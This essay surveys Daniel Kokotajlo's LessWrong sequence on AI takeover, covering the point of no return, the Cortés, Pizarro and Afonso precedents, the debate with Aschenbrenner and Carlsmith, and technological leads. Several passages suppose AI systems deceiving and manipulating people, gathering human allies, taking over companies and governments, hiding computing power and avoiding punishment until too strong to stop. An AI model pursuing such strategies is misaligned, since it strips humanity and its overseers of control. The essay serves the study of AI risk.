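# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future": Conquest, the Point of No Return and Economic Growth

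## The eight posts and the point of no return

*Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future* is a sequence of eight posts by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The posts are about how AI systems could gain control over the world's future against the wishes of the people in it, which is called AI takeover. Kokotajlo wrote them separately and grouped them after noticing a shared theme. Most use episodes from history as precedents. For readers with little time, he recommends two posts, one on the date of AI takeover and one against using economic output to measure AI progress. For those with time for a third, he recommends the one on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests.

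The posts belong to a debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest influence on the world to far exceeding human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the picture of a single project building an AI that improves itself in an "intelligence explosion". The project or its AI then holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to take over the world if it tries. This would be a fast takeoff, lasting months or less, with little warning from weaker systems. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases the reply he kept hearing, whose supporters often cite the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. On this view, AI will arrive more as the Industrial Revolution did, with growth spread over many projects that trade with and steal from one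 another. The runner-up is never far behind, and coalitions form against whoever leads. This slow or soft takeoff would take years, and people often picture it as the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo mostly argues on the assumption of a slow takeoff, but he thinks people draw too much comfort from it. In his first post on this, he argued that if technology advances 10 times faster, a 3-year lead holds as much progress as a 30-year lead did before. If it advances 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years is enough. He argued that a project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries, provided that secrets did not also start to leak ten times faster. He later decided that one of the post's key arguments was flawed and wrote a second post to correct it.

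The eight posts date from August 2019 to August 2021. The soft takeoff post came first, on 23 August 2019. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* followed on 29 February 2020, and *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the transcript of a short talk, on 17 July. Three posts date from the end of 2020: *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October), *Persuasion Tools: AI takeover without AGI or agency?* (20 November) and *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (29 December). The correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, came on 10 January 2021, and *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year forecast, in August 2021.

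Kokotajlo wrote only part of the sequence for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI and large-scale suffering, though the Center's website has copies of several posts. The Center hired him in 2020, according to its account of that year on the EA Forum page *Does the Center on Long-Term Risk get funding from the Long-Term Future Fund?*. His conquistador post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), is older than his posts for the Center. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, and gave an AI Impacts email address for corrections. When he reviewed the post in December 2021, he regretted that he still had not written the "capstone posts" meant to tie the sequence together. The sequence still has none, and it ends with *What 2026 looks like*. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI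 Futures Project, where he co-wrote the scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. He discussed *AI 2040* with Lawfare (2026).

### Stronger than everyone else combined

Kokotajlo argues against a model of conquest in which an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. On this view, the actor can start out as a great power, like the United States or China, or it can grow much faster than everyone else for a while. A new AI starts in a laboratory with little money and no army, so it would have to grow this fast. That would require an intelligence explosion in one place, which won't happen if progress is broad and continuous. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), Kokotajlo said that people who reason this way conclude that only an AI with god-like intelligence or technology could take over.

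He calls one version of this the China Argument. China is far more capable than the most capable human but cannot take over the world, so an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people can) would have to surpass the most capable human by a huge margin before it could. The inference works only if strength before any fighting or bargaining determines who ends up in charge, and Kokotajlo denies that it does.

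In the talk, Kokotajlo describes takeover as diplomacy, a process of getting people to obey you. A would-be ruler does this partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by being a better Schelling point, a candidate people back because they expect everyone else to. The ruler need not defeat all the rivals at once, since each victory brings allies for the next fight and some rivals change sides without fighting. Kokotajlo's evidence is the conquistadors, whose armies came to consist mostly of local allies.

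Suppose an actor with a thousandth of the world's strength doubles its strength with every victory. After nine victories it has 512 thousandths, more than everyone else combined, though at each step it only had to beat its next opponent. A defender of the old model will answer that the others do not have to fight it one at a time. If they see the pattern after the third or fourth victory, they can unite, as the coalitions in the slow-takeoff picture are supposed to do. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the people who stand to lose recognise the danger early and manage to act together, which depends on them at least as much as on the AI.

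Kokotajlo believes the "stronger than the rest" model has influenced people's estimates of the risk. In his 2021 review he cites a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance of takeover even assuming that unaligned AI systems, ones whose aims conflict with ours, had escaped, sought power and done at least a trillion dollars of damage. The model may explain that number, but someone who had never heard of the China Argument could also arrive at 40% by expecting governments to respond forcefully to a trillion-dollar disaster.

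### When it is too late

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that people who want to prevent takeover should care about the point of no return, the day when the people working to reduce AI risk, himself included, "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. This comes before the day an AI or a group of AIs is firmly in political control, ordering humans about and monopolising violence. Two months later, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he described the point of no return as the day "we lose most of our ability". It could be the day an unaligned AI builds swarms of tiny robots. He thinks it is more likely to be the day somebody deploys the AI, the day it finishes training, or some time years earlier, when less advanced systems cause things to go badly wrong. It may also come before economic growth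 visibly speeds up.

He gives three examples, and in none of them does an AI govern anybody.

Suppose first that a laboratory has contained a superhuman AGI that can pursue goals of its own, but nobody knows how to align it, or make it want what its makers want. Other groups will soon have their own version, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. They will deploy theirs, and only another unaligned AGI will be able to oppose it. The conquest might take years, but in Kokotajlo's view it is already too late to prevent it. This conclusion assumes that alignment stays unsolved for the short time remaining and that the rivals cannot be persuaded. If either assumption does not fully hold, people can still do something to prevent the conquest.

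In the next case, many weak and narrow AIs, none of them superhuman, are at work in the economy and have begun to drive a slow takeoff. Capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques. There is so much money in AI that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down or to keep AIs out of positions of power. The people worried about AI wish they had built a political movement when the opposition was weaker.

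That may not be a point of *no* return. A reader commenting on *AI timelines and points of no return* (2025) took up the essay's "soft" version of the idea, the moment when people could still turn the AI systems off in theory but there is not enough geopolitical will left to do it. The reader objected that this will is absent now but may emerge later and vanish again. Kokotajlo has since welcomed such a change. In August 2026 he told Lawfare how encouraged he was by a petition, signed by a thousand AI company employees, that asked for governments to have the ability to slow AI development. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, although until recently their stated plan had been to race ahead. An endorsement is easy to give and may lead to nothing, but this one suggests that the second example needs a further premise, that the opposition lasts until the AIs are too powerful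 for a change of heart to matter.

In the last example, AI is still not very capable except at persuasion. Everything has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, because the factions that hold their attention have more money and data, and therefore better persuasion tools, than the people trying to warn them. Alternatively, the community worried about AI risk has fallen apart or become worse at seeking the truth.

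Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, develops this idea further and labels the result speculation. He opens with a prediction by Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong writer, that one day you will be able to type in any conclusion and a target audience, and a machine will return the most convincing arguments for it. Dai predicts that after that, nobody will be able to join a discussion without risking their values. A second commenter, Benquo, wonders whether most people already live in that world. If taking arguments at face value leaves you open to manipulation, it makes sense to ignore them and consider whether the speaker seems to be on your side.

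Kokotajlo's own forecast is much milder than either. He expects persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, so that "collective epistemology", a society's ability to work out together what is true, gets worse without collapsing. Even a small decline worries him, because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice and solve its problems with AI, and more prone to wars and revolutions. A decline only among the people who work on AI risk, or among those they hope to influence, would be almost as bad. Such a decline would bring the point of no return closer even if AI had become no more capable at anything except persuasion.

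This fits awkwardly with the example it is meant to support, in which persuasion tools have "destroyed" collective epistemology. A month later, he considered that extreme unlikely, and the decline he does expect would not by itself end anyone's influence. It would make the other two examples more likely, because it would be harder to persuade a rival laboratory or to organise against an industry. He still kept the stronger version in mind. When he later listed the main AI abilities that could bring on the point of no return, he included persuasion tools good enough to cause major ideological strife, along with the acceleration of research. He did concede that the post's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", was a mistake, after a reader pointed out that most people would not call worse public debate AI takeover.

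### Career plans and Toby Ord

Kokotajlo wrote the October post because the subject kept coming up when people discussed their careers. People usually reason from timelines, which are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. If timelines are short, a plan that takes long to pay off is a bad plan, because AI may have taken over by then. Kokotajlo argues that the plan has to pay off before the point of no return, not just before takeover. A student who begins a six-year doctorate and expects takeover in fifteen years would have nine useful years after graduating if takeover were the deadline. She would have four if the point of no return came five years before takeover, and one if it came eight years before.

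In a later edit, Kokotajlo distinguished points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, which could also end someone's chance to reduce AI risk. He says forecasts about AI should leave out the non-AI causes, but a decision about graduate school should take them into account.

He does not claim to have invented the idea. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an irrevocable collapse. Ord recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event. Ord's example is climate change, whose effects are so delayed that people may pass the point of no return long before they feel the worst. Climate change is a somewhat easier case than Kokotajlo's examples because the delay is largely physical. In his examples, the obstacle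 is mostly other people, who won't listen or won't give up the money, and it is much harder to know when they can no longer be persuaded.

### The falling ball

The most searching criticism came from a reviewer during LessWrong's yearly review of old posts. The reviewer accepted the practical message that the time to prevent something is before it happens, but accused Kokotajlo of a "mind projection fallacy", which means mistaking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the world. The reviewer argued that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions.

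The reviewer illustrates the point with a falling ball and a net. The comment confuses force with momentum, but the example works well with the right units. A 1 kg ball dropped from rest speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second, so its momentum (mass times speed) grows by 9.8 kg·m/s every second. A net that can stop any object with momentum up to *P* therefore works until *t* = *P*/9.8 seconds after the drop. A net that holds 19.6 kg·m/s works until 2 seconds, and one that holds 29.4 works until 3. If the ball falls from 60 metres and air resistance is negligible, it takes about 3.5 seconds to reach the ground, and that time does not depend on the net's strength.

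The time of impact doesn't depend on the net, but the point of no return does. The reviewer adds that it would be strange to look up the point of no return first and use it to decide how strong a net to buy. Similarly, a research group with ten staff and a government that can close data centres have different means of preventing an AI takeover, so "the" date of takeover is different for each.

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this and was not much troubled by it. He replied that he had written "we", and that the date is relative to a group of people, or a single person, whose current influence could shrink drastically. Another reader supported him, pointing out that the post's first sentence defines the point of no return by what "we" can do.

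The reviewer was not satisfied and raised a harder problem. Real influence is complicated, the reviewer argued, and there is no reason to expect it to run out at an identifiable moment. Someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think that most of it has already been lost. Some was lost when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything for the alignment problem in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks did not discover natural selection. Kokotajlo had allowed in the post that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this might have already begun, but the reviewer thought this was the real situation and that Kokotajlo had treated it as an afterthought.

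Kokotajlo answered that his definition rules this out. It measures loss from the influence "we" have at present, so earlier losses are irrelevant, and the point of no return comes "when what little influence we have left mostly dries up". This handles the case of the ancient Greeks, but not a steady decline. If a group's influence halves every five years and "mostly" means 90%, the point of no return falls about 17 years after whatever day you start counting. Someone who asks in 2020 gets 2037, and someone who asks in 2030 gets 2047, even though the decline has gone as both expected. If "mostly" means half, the answers become 2025 and 2035. The date is a poor thing to forecast because it depends on when you ask and shifts by twelve years with the reading of one word.

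The definition works better if influence drops suddenly, as in the example of the locked-in AGI, where the outcome depends on the few months before a rival deploys. It also works better for a person with a particular plan. The student can ask when her research will no longer be able to change what a laboratory does, just as the owner of a known net can work out how long it will hold. Her answer will differ from a lobbyist's or a minister's, but it is the one she needs to decide about the doctorate.

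## How Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso are used as precedents

How soon people lose the ability to stop an AI depends partly on how strong it must be to take over. Kokotajlo thinks it may need much less strength than people assume, and his main evidence is three conquests of the early sixteenth century. The figures below come from his post for AI Impacts, in which he summarised Wikipedia and warned that he was not a historian.

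### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire and its several million people. He destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. On the way to Tenochtitlán, the island capital of more than 200,000 people, he fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him warily, and Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. Then a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, because his expedition was illegal. Cortés left 200 men with the emperor, marched to the coast, beat the newcomers and took the survivors into his army. The people of the capital had begun to rebel by the time he got back. In July 1520 the Spaniards killed the emperor and fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They sheltered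 in Tlaxcala, where people were already thinking of rebelling. From there Cortés raised a general revolt while smallpox spread. He and his allies took Tenochtitlán in 1521, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies.

Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much bigger than the Aztec one, but it was in the middle of a civil war and a plague. The emperor had just defeated his brother and agreed to meet Pizarro, who had promised that he came in peace. Pizarro's men ambushed the emperor's retinue and seized him. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, then killed him, allied with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards went on ruling through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Spain did not fully control the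 region until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, helped his king draw up a plan in 1506 to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there. By Kokotajlo's account, he had carried it out by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He had more support from home than Cortés and Pizarro, and he wanted ports, not whole empires. But his enemies had gunpowder, in several battles they had more cannons than he did, and he had no help from plague or civil war.

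### The argument from the conquests

Kokotajlo reasons from these cases roughly as follows:

1. The conquerors had a minuscule share of the world's resources. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlán had, and Spain and Portugal committed only a small part of their strength.
2. Their technology and their strategic and diplomatic skill were better than their opponents', but not that much better.
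3. They knew very little about the places they entered. When Cortés landed, the Spaniards had known of the Americas for less than three decades.
4. They were disunited. Cortés fought a Spanish army, Pizarro fought a civil war against other conquistadors, and Afonso took Malacca against a rival's orders.
5. They won anyway, so a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly in spite of all this.
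6. A small AI with a modest advantage might therefore take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances.

Kokotajlo claims only that such a takeover is less implausible than people sometimes think, and he says the cases prove nothing about AI. The word "quickly" fits Peru less well than the other two cases, because the fighting there lasted forty years.

Kokotajlo argues that technology explains only part of the conquerors' success. He imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and leaving. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He concludes that the Spaniards had something besides equipment, and guesses it was strategic and diplomatic skill, such as knowing how to win allies, when they could get away with breaking their word and which outrages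 people would tolerate. He thinks it unlikely that three commanders from one small region at one time were all born geniuses, so he attributes their skill to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés.

The 500 warriors would also have belonged to one of the local peoples and inherited its enemies, and they could not have claimed to speak for a powerful king across the sea. Kokotajlo says this claim may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. So even if he is right about the warriors, that would show that equipment was not enough, but it would not establish that skill was the missing part. He seems to have been less than certain about skill himself. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he recorded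 what he expected to conclude from further reading. He gave an 80% chance that he would find the Aztecs understood Spanish technology and tactics noticeably less well than the Spaniards understood the Aztecs', but only 65% that he would find the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning.

### How 500 men became an army

In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described how Cortés gathered allies. After two years of this, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlán, against between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztecs. The Spaniards were about 1% of their own side. The two sides were broadly similar in size, though the estimates range from the Aztecs outnumbering Cortés's army by nearly four to one to his army outnumbering them by five to two.

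The 1,000 men were part of a large coalition that defeated another large coalition, and they ended up ruling both. This makes their victory less surprising than if they had beaten an army a hundred times their size alone. It also makes the politics more interesting, because about 99% of the winning side had helped to put the other 1% in charge.

Kokotajlo at first looked for a multiplier that would relate the conquistadors' numbers to the size of the force they could defeat. In the discussion of the talk, he said he would have guessed from a list of their assets that they could beat a force ten times their size, but they defeated empires about 10,000 times bigger. A reader replied that a multiplier is the wrong model if conquering one group helps you conquer others. Conquest would then behave more like an epidemic, and once the conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the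 conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed and dropped the multiplier.

For example, a force of 500 that grows by half with every victory passes 100,000 after 14 victories. If it starts with 5,000, it needs 8. If it loses a tenth of its strength with every victory, it never reaches 100,000, whatever size it starts at. On this model, whether an AI gains or loses support each time it wins matters more than whether it is stronger than its opponents.

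Another reader asked why nobody has ever ruled the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that empires get harder to hold as they grow, because messages have farther to travel and the ruling group is less cohesive when its enemies are weak and distant. A commenter put the usual ceiling for premodern empires at around 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation. Distance would be much less of a problem for an AI than it was for the Mongols, though a falling-out among the victors might be just as serious.

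### What an AI would have in common with Cortés

Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who do not, rather than a war of humans against robots. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to put down the rest. He thinks this might not need any new physical technology, only better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers and producing propaganda. When someone at the talk asked for a modern equivalent of Spanish armour, he suggested a rifle with a camera that fires at the moment the bullet will hit, so a soldier could hold it out from behind cover and wave it in front of the target. He added that he expected a real AI takeover to be mostly non-military.

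One step in the comparison is weak. Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors with experience, and an AI would have no experience of taking over the world, so he supposes that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits. But much of the conquistadors' advantage came from knowing what to expect when their opponents did not. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example that kidnapping an emperor works, and the Inca emperor apparently knew nothing of it. Both an AI and the people guarding against it can read about the two kidnappings.

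Kokotajlo also argues that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning after all, his conclusion is stronger, because they won with fewer advantages. That holds only if an AI could also have whatever did help them. If they were mostly lucky, the case for worrying about AI is weaker.

A reader on the EA Forum asked why such takeovers don't happen today, when many countries and small companies have internal conflicts that an outsider could exploit. The reader suggested several answers, including that a leading nation would punish the attempt and that takeovers do happen but quietly, for instance through blackmail. If fear of punishment prevents takeovers, an AI would have to avoid attention until it was too strong to punish. If they already happen quietly, today's world is more like Cortés's than it appears.

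People still argue this way. On the LessWrong page *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, one contributor linked Kokotajlo's post and said that the conquistadors did nothing "magical" to defeat the Aztecs. The best-known recent book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is about much stronger systems. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in it that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Someone could accept that and still feel safe with AI that is only somewhat better than people, but Kokotajlo's argument, if it works, undermines that sense of safety.

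These precedents don't show that the AI of 2026 is capable enough to take over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, but it also cites the year's International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Cortés was very good at most of these, so "modestly superior" is still a demanding standard.

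### The China argument and Carlsmith's 40%

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, made what Kokotajlo calls the China Argument at length when he reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described China as an agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, badly misaligned and probably seeking power. He argued that competition keeps China in check, as it does Amazon, and would do the same to a misaligned AI in a world full of other capable AIs. He made an exception for an AI that somebody suddenly builds in a garage in a world like ours.

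Carlsmith replied that people can lose power without any single AI taking it all. No one human rules the world, and humans hold one another in check, but chimpanzees are still powerless. He imagined several powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website and each strong enough to restrain the others. If people can no longer compete with any of them, the balance among the AIs does not help people. He also thought one AI might gain a decisive advantage even though no human institution has, because technology may be far more powerful by then and change much faster.

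This makes it hard to blame the China argument for Carlsmith's own estimate, as Kokotajlo did in his 2021 review. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming each time that the earlier steps had come true:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
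| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Kokotajlo objects to the second 40%. Carlsmith defended it by pointing out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, and that people may respond to a disaster by recalling products, passing laws or banning whole classes of system. He also wrote that things would look "dire" by then. Carlsmith doesn't assume here that an AI must be stronger than everyone else combined. He lists money, persuasion and hired human labour among the ways an AI could gain power, which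 is close to Kokotajlo's picture. They differ more over how well people would react to a warning of that size.

Doubling the estimate to 80% would double the total to about 10%. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022, but he gave no new figures for the separate steps, so the change does not show that he had adopted Kokotajlo's view of this step. Kokotajlo was more pessimistic in any case. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he said that multiplying his own six numbers somewhat understated his pessimism. One of his reasons was the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which multiplying many probabilities tends to give an answer that is too low.

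### Would rival AIs work together?

When a Spanish force arrived to arrest Cortés, he beat it and came back with a bigger army, so any Aztec who hoped to benefit from the Spaniards' infighting would have been disappointed. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to play the conquistadors off against one another, as the conquistadors did with the locals. He thinks cunning was only part of the answer, and that the Spaniards were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". This mostly restates the puzzle. He has also compared AIs to the European empires, which fought each other constantly but still divided much of the world among themselves, so a colonised people that trusted the balance of power to protect it would have been disastrously wrong.

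Aschenbrenner found this kind of cooperation implausible. Many different AIs would have to fail in the same way and deceive people together from the start, with plenty of chances for one to defect. American and Chinese military AIs, for example, would have orders to fight each other. Carlsmith answered that he was not assuming collaboration. If nobody knows how to align advanced AI, everybody who builds it will build a misaligned one, and these AIs can do harm separately. He also doubted that setting one AI against another is easy. To make sure your AI wins, you have to give it more autonomy and resources, and then you depend on it. The Tlaxcalans came to depend on Cortés in much the same way.

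Aschenbrenner made the more practical suggestion of cutting off the AI's computing power. The US Navy could stop shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith replied that an AI needs far less computing power once it is trained, that it might hide or defend what it has, and that it might be working inside a company or government that nobody is willing to bomb. These are good reasons to doubt that the plan would always work, but people would still have an option that the Aztecs lacked, provided they used it early.

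### How long a lead lasts

An AI or company with a modest advantage also has to keep it long enough to use it. Kokotajlo addressed this in an earlier post on soft takeoff, which he described as an argument by analogy to history and at best one argument among many. He argued that since the Industrial Revolution a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough for a decisive strategic advantage, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so a company might start with one and only have to keep it for a few years.

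Nobody took over the world this way during the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo's explanation was that ideas leaked. Rivals had decades to steal them and an entire economy to steal them from, while an AI company could hoard its ideas for the few years or months that mattered. Hoarding would cost the company some sales, but being the known leader would attract talent and investment, and large companies can lobby for rules that hold back their competitors.

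In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo retracted the argument because he had confused two measures of a project's lead, the number of ideas it has that its rivals lack and the time they would need to catch up. For example, a project with 100 private ideas is two years ahead of rivals that find 50 a year. If the rivals speed up tenfold, to 500 a year, the same 100 ideas put it only 0.2 years ahead. The lead needed for a decisive advantage also shrinks, from 30 years to 3, but it is 1,500 ideas at either pace. The project therefore has a fifteenth of what it needs both before and after the takeoff.

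The leading project could keep its lead in time if its own discoveries sped it up. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. This happens if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. He thinks it more realistic that the leader gets perhaps 10% of its new ideas from its own research and the rest from public work, which is like a strong wind pushing both cars. Its lead in ideas then grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a 3-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as it would have been to turn a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

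A reader thought the post's main claim still held, since a soft takeoff *can* still lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed, but said the argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to stay ahead. He made an exception for a very uneven takeoff. He guessed, without offering a calculation, that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough. Another reader asked whether the advantage should depend on ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo said maybe, and called his model "a bit janky". He wished for data on whether the lead needed has really shrunk as progress has accelerated, and without such data the 30-year figure is also a guess.

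Kokotajlo was surprised that Paul Christiano, whose views he had been arguing against, partly agreed with him. Christiano thought that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that takes over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than one that goes to war with the United States. This would usually happen after AIs that the company built or bought had taken over the company itself. Such a takeover is closer than war to what Cortés did when he ruled through a captive emperor, and it requires an advantage over the people in one capital, not over the whole world.

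Kokotajlo admitted that he was confused, because his corrected model implied that leads tend to disappear, but he read history as full of rapid takeovers and upsets. He thought that one man could have come to rule the world in the twentieth century if events had gone somewhat differently. The model and the history may conflict less than he feared. His 30-year figure was the lead that an actor would need to dominate everyone else, but in the conquistador posts he argues that a conqueror can start with less. An actor that gathers allies as it goes can succeed with a smaller lead that lasts for less time. The retraction is then less damaging to the case for worrying about takeover, but more of that case depends on whether people would side with the AI, which can't be determined by calculating leads.

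## What historians and readers dispute about the conquests

Several readers told Kokotajlo that he had misread the three conquests. Matthew Barnett, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, pressed him hardest. Readers also cited work by the historians Matthew Restall and Bret Devereaux and the international relations scholar J. C. Sharman against him, though none of the three wrote in reply to Kokotajlo.

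### Disease

Barnett argued that the Spanish won mainly because Native Americans had no immunity to Old World diseases such as smallpox and measles, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He relied on Charles Mann's *1493* and on the work of Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond. According to Diamond, smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and then his heir, which started the civil war that was under way when Pizarro arrived. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where many states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas, but Europeans did not conquer them until the late nineteenth century. Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases, and the Europeans needed quinine against malaria.

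Kokotajlo thought the African case supported his argument. If disease kept Europeans out, their failure there doesn't count against their technology and experience. If they had stayed healthy and still lost, their success in America would look more like a fluke. He also pointed out that disease did not help Afonso, and *Conquerors* (2016), Imperial & Global Forum's review of Roger Crowley's history of the Portuguese, supports him on this. He argued that even a 90% loss of population would not change much, because it would still be surprising for the Spaniards to conquer a region 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000 times.

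Barnett replied that a society which loses 90% of its people hardly exists any more. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90% of the Spanish had died. Both men accepted another reader's numerical summary of their disagreement. Kokotajlo thinks a state that loses 90% of its people loses about 90% of its power. Barnett thinks it loses 99.9% or more, because the survivors can no longer coordinate. After a 99.9% loss of power, a region 10,000 times the invaders' size would be only as strong as one 10 times their size. Kokotajlo had expected the invaders to be able to overcome about that ratio, so on Barnett's figure their success needs no further explanation.

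But 90% is too high for the years of the conquests. Kokotajlo recalled a loss of about half at the time, with later epidemics adding to it, and Barnett himself later cited 40% for the Aztecs. Three epidemics that each kill half the population leave an eighth of it, so a first loss of about half is consistent with an eventual loss of around 90%. On Kokotajlo's proportional rule, a region 10,000 times the invaders' size would still have been 5,000 or 6,000 times their size. Barnett answered that the epidemics did more damage than the death toll shows. Many survivors were blind or too weak to fight, nobody tended the crops, and people who knew nothing of germs may have blamed one another.

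Kokotajlo suggested the Black Death as a test. It killed a comparable share of Europeans, and he predicted, without researching it, that no small band of outsiders had taken over a large region as a result. The comparison is of limited use because the plague also killed Europe's neighbours, so there were no immune outsiders ready to invade.

The timing of the smallpox epidemic in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument. Smallpox came only after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, taken the emperor hostage and ruled through him for months, so it cannot explain those successes. It also killed Tlaxcalans. But it may well have helped Cortés take Tenochtitlan in 1521, since Restall lists smallpox and starvation among the defenders' miseries during the siege. In Peru, the epidemic came before the conquest. Kokotajlo argued that people there were already rebuilding when Pizarro arrived, but the civil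 war had only just ended.

Barnett overstated the agreement among historians when he described his view as the historical consensus. Sharman does give disease more weight than arms in the Americas, according to StrategyPage's review of his book. Devereaux thinks disease alone would probably have been enough, but he thinks the same of several other advantages. An essay at History News Network warns against using germs as a blanket explanation, partly because doing so plays down the violence. Disease was probably not necessary for Cortés's early success, but Pizarro's is hard to explain without it.

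### Predictions before reading

Kokotajlo decided to read more, and worried that he would find support for whatever he already thought. Before starting William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of the two conquests, which runs to 1,400 pages, he published a list of predictions. He later marked them himself:

| Prediction | Probability | His result |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed at least a tenth as many of Cortés's allies as of his enemies, and at most ten times as many | 80% | Yes, though the book gives no numbers |
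| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
| The book shows disease helping the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Between unclear and no |
| Cortés knew more than the Aztec leaders about earlier contacts between Europeans and Americans | 90% | Probably yes, but less clearly than he expected |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
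| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Cortés's technologies rank, by importance: armour, horses, steel weapons, guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| Disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing numbers and starting a civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro modelled his strategy on Cortés's | 90% | Yes, he even interviewed Cortés |
| The Incas knew at most vaguely what had happened to the Aztecs | 90% | Yes, they knew nothing |

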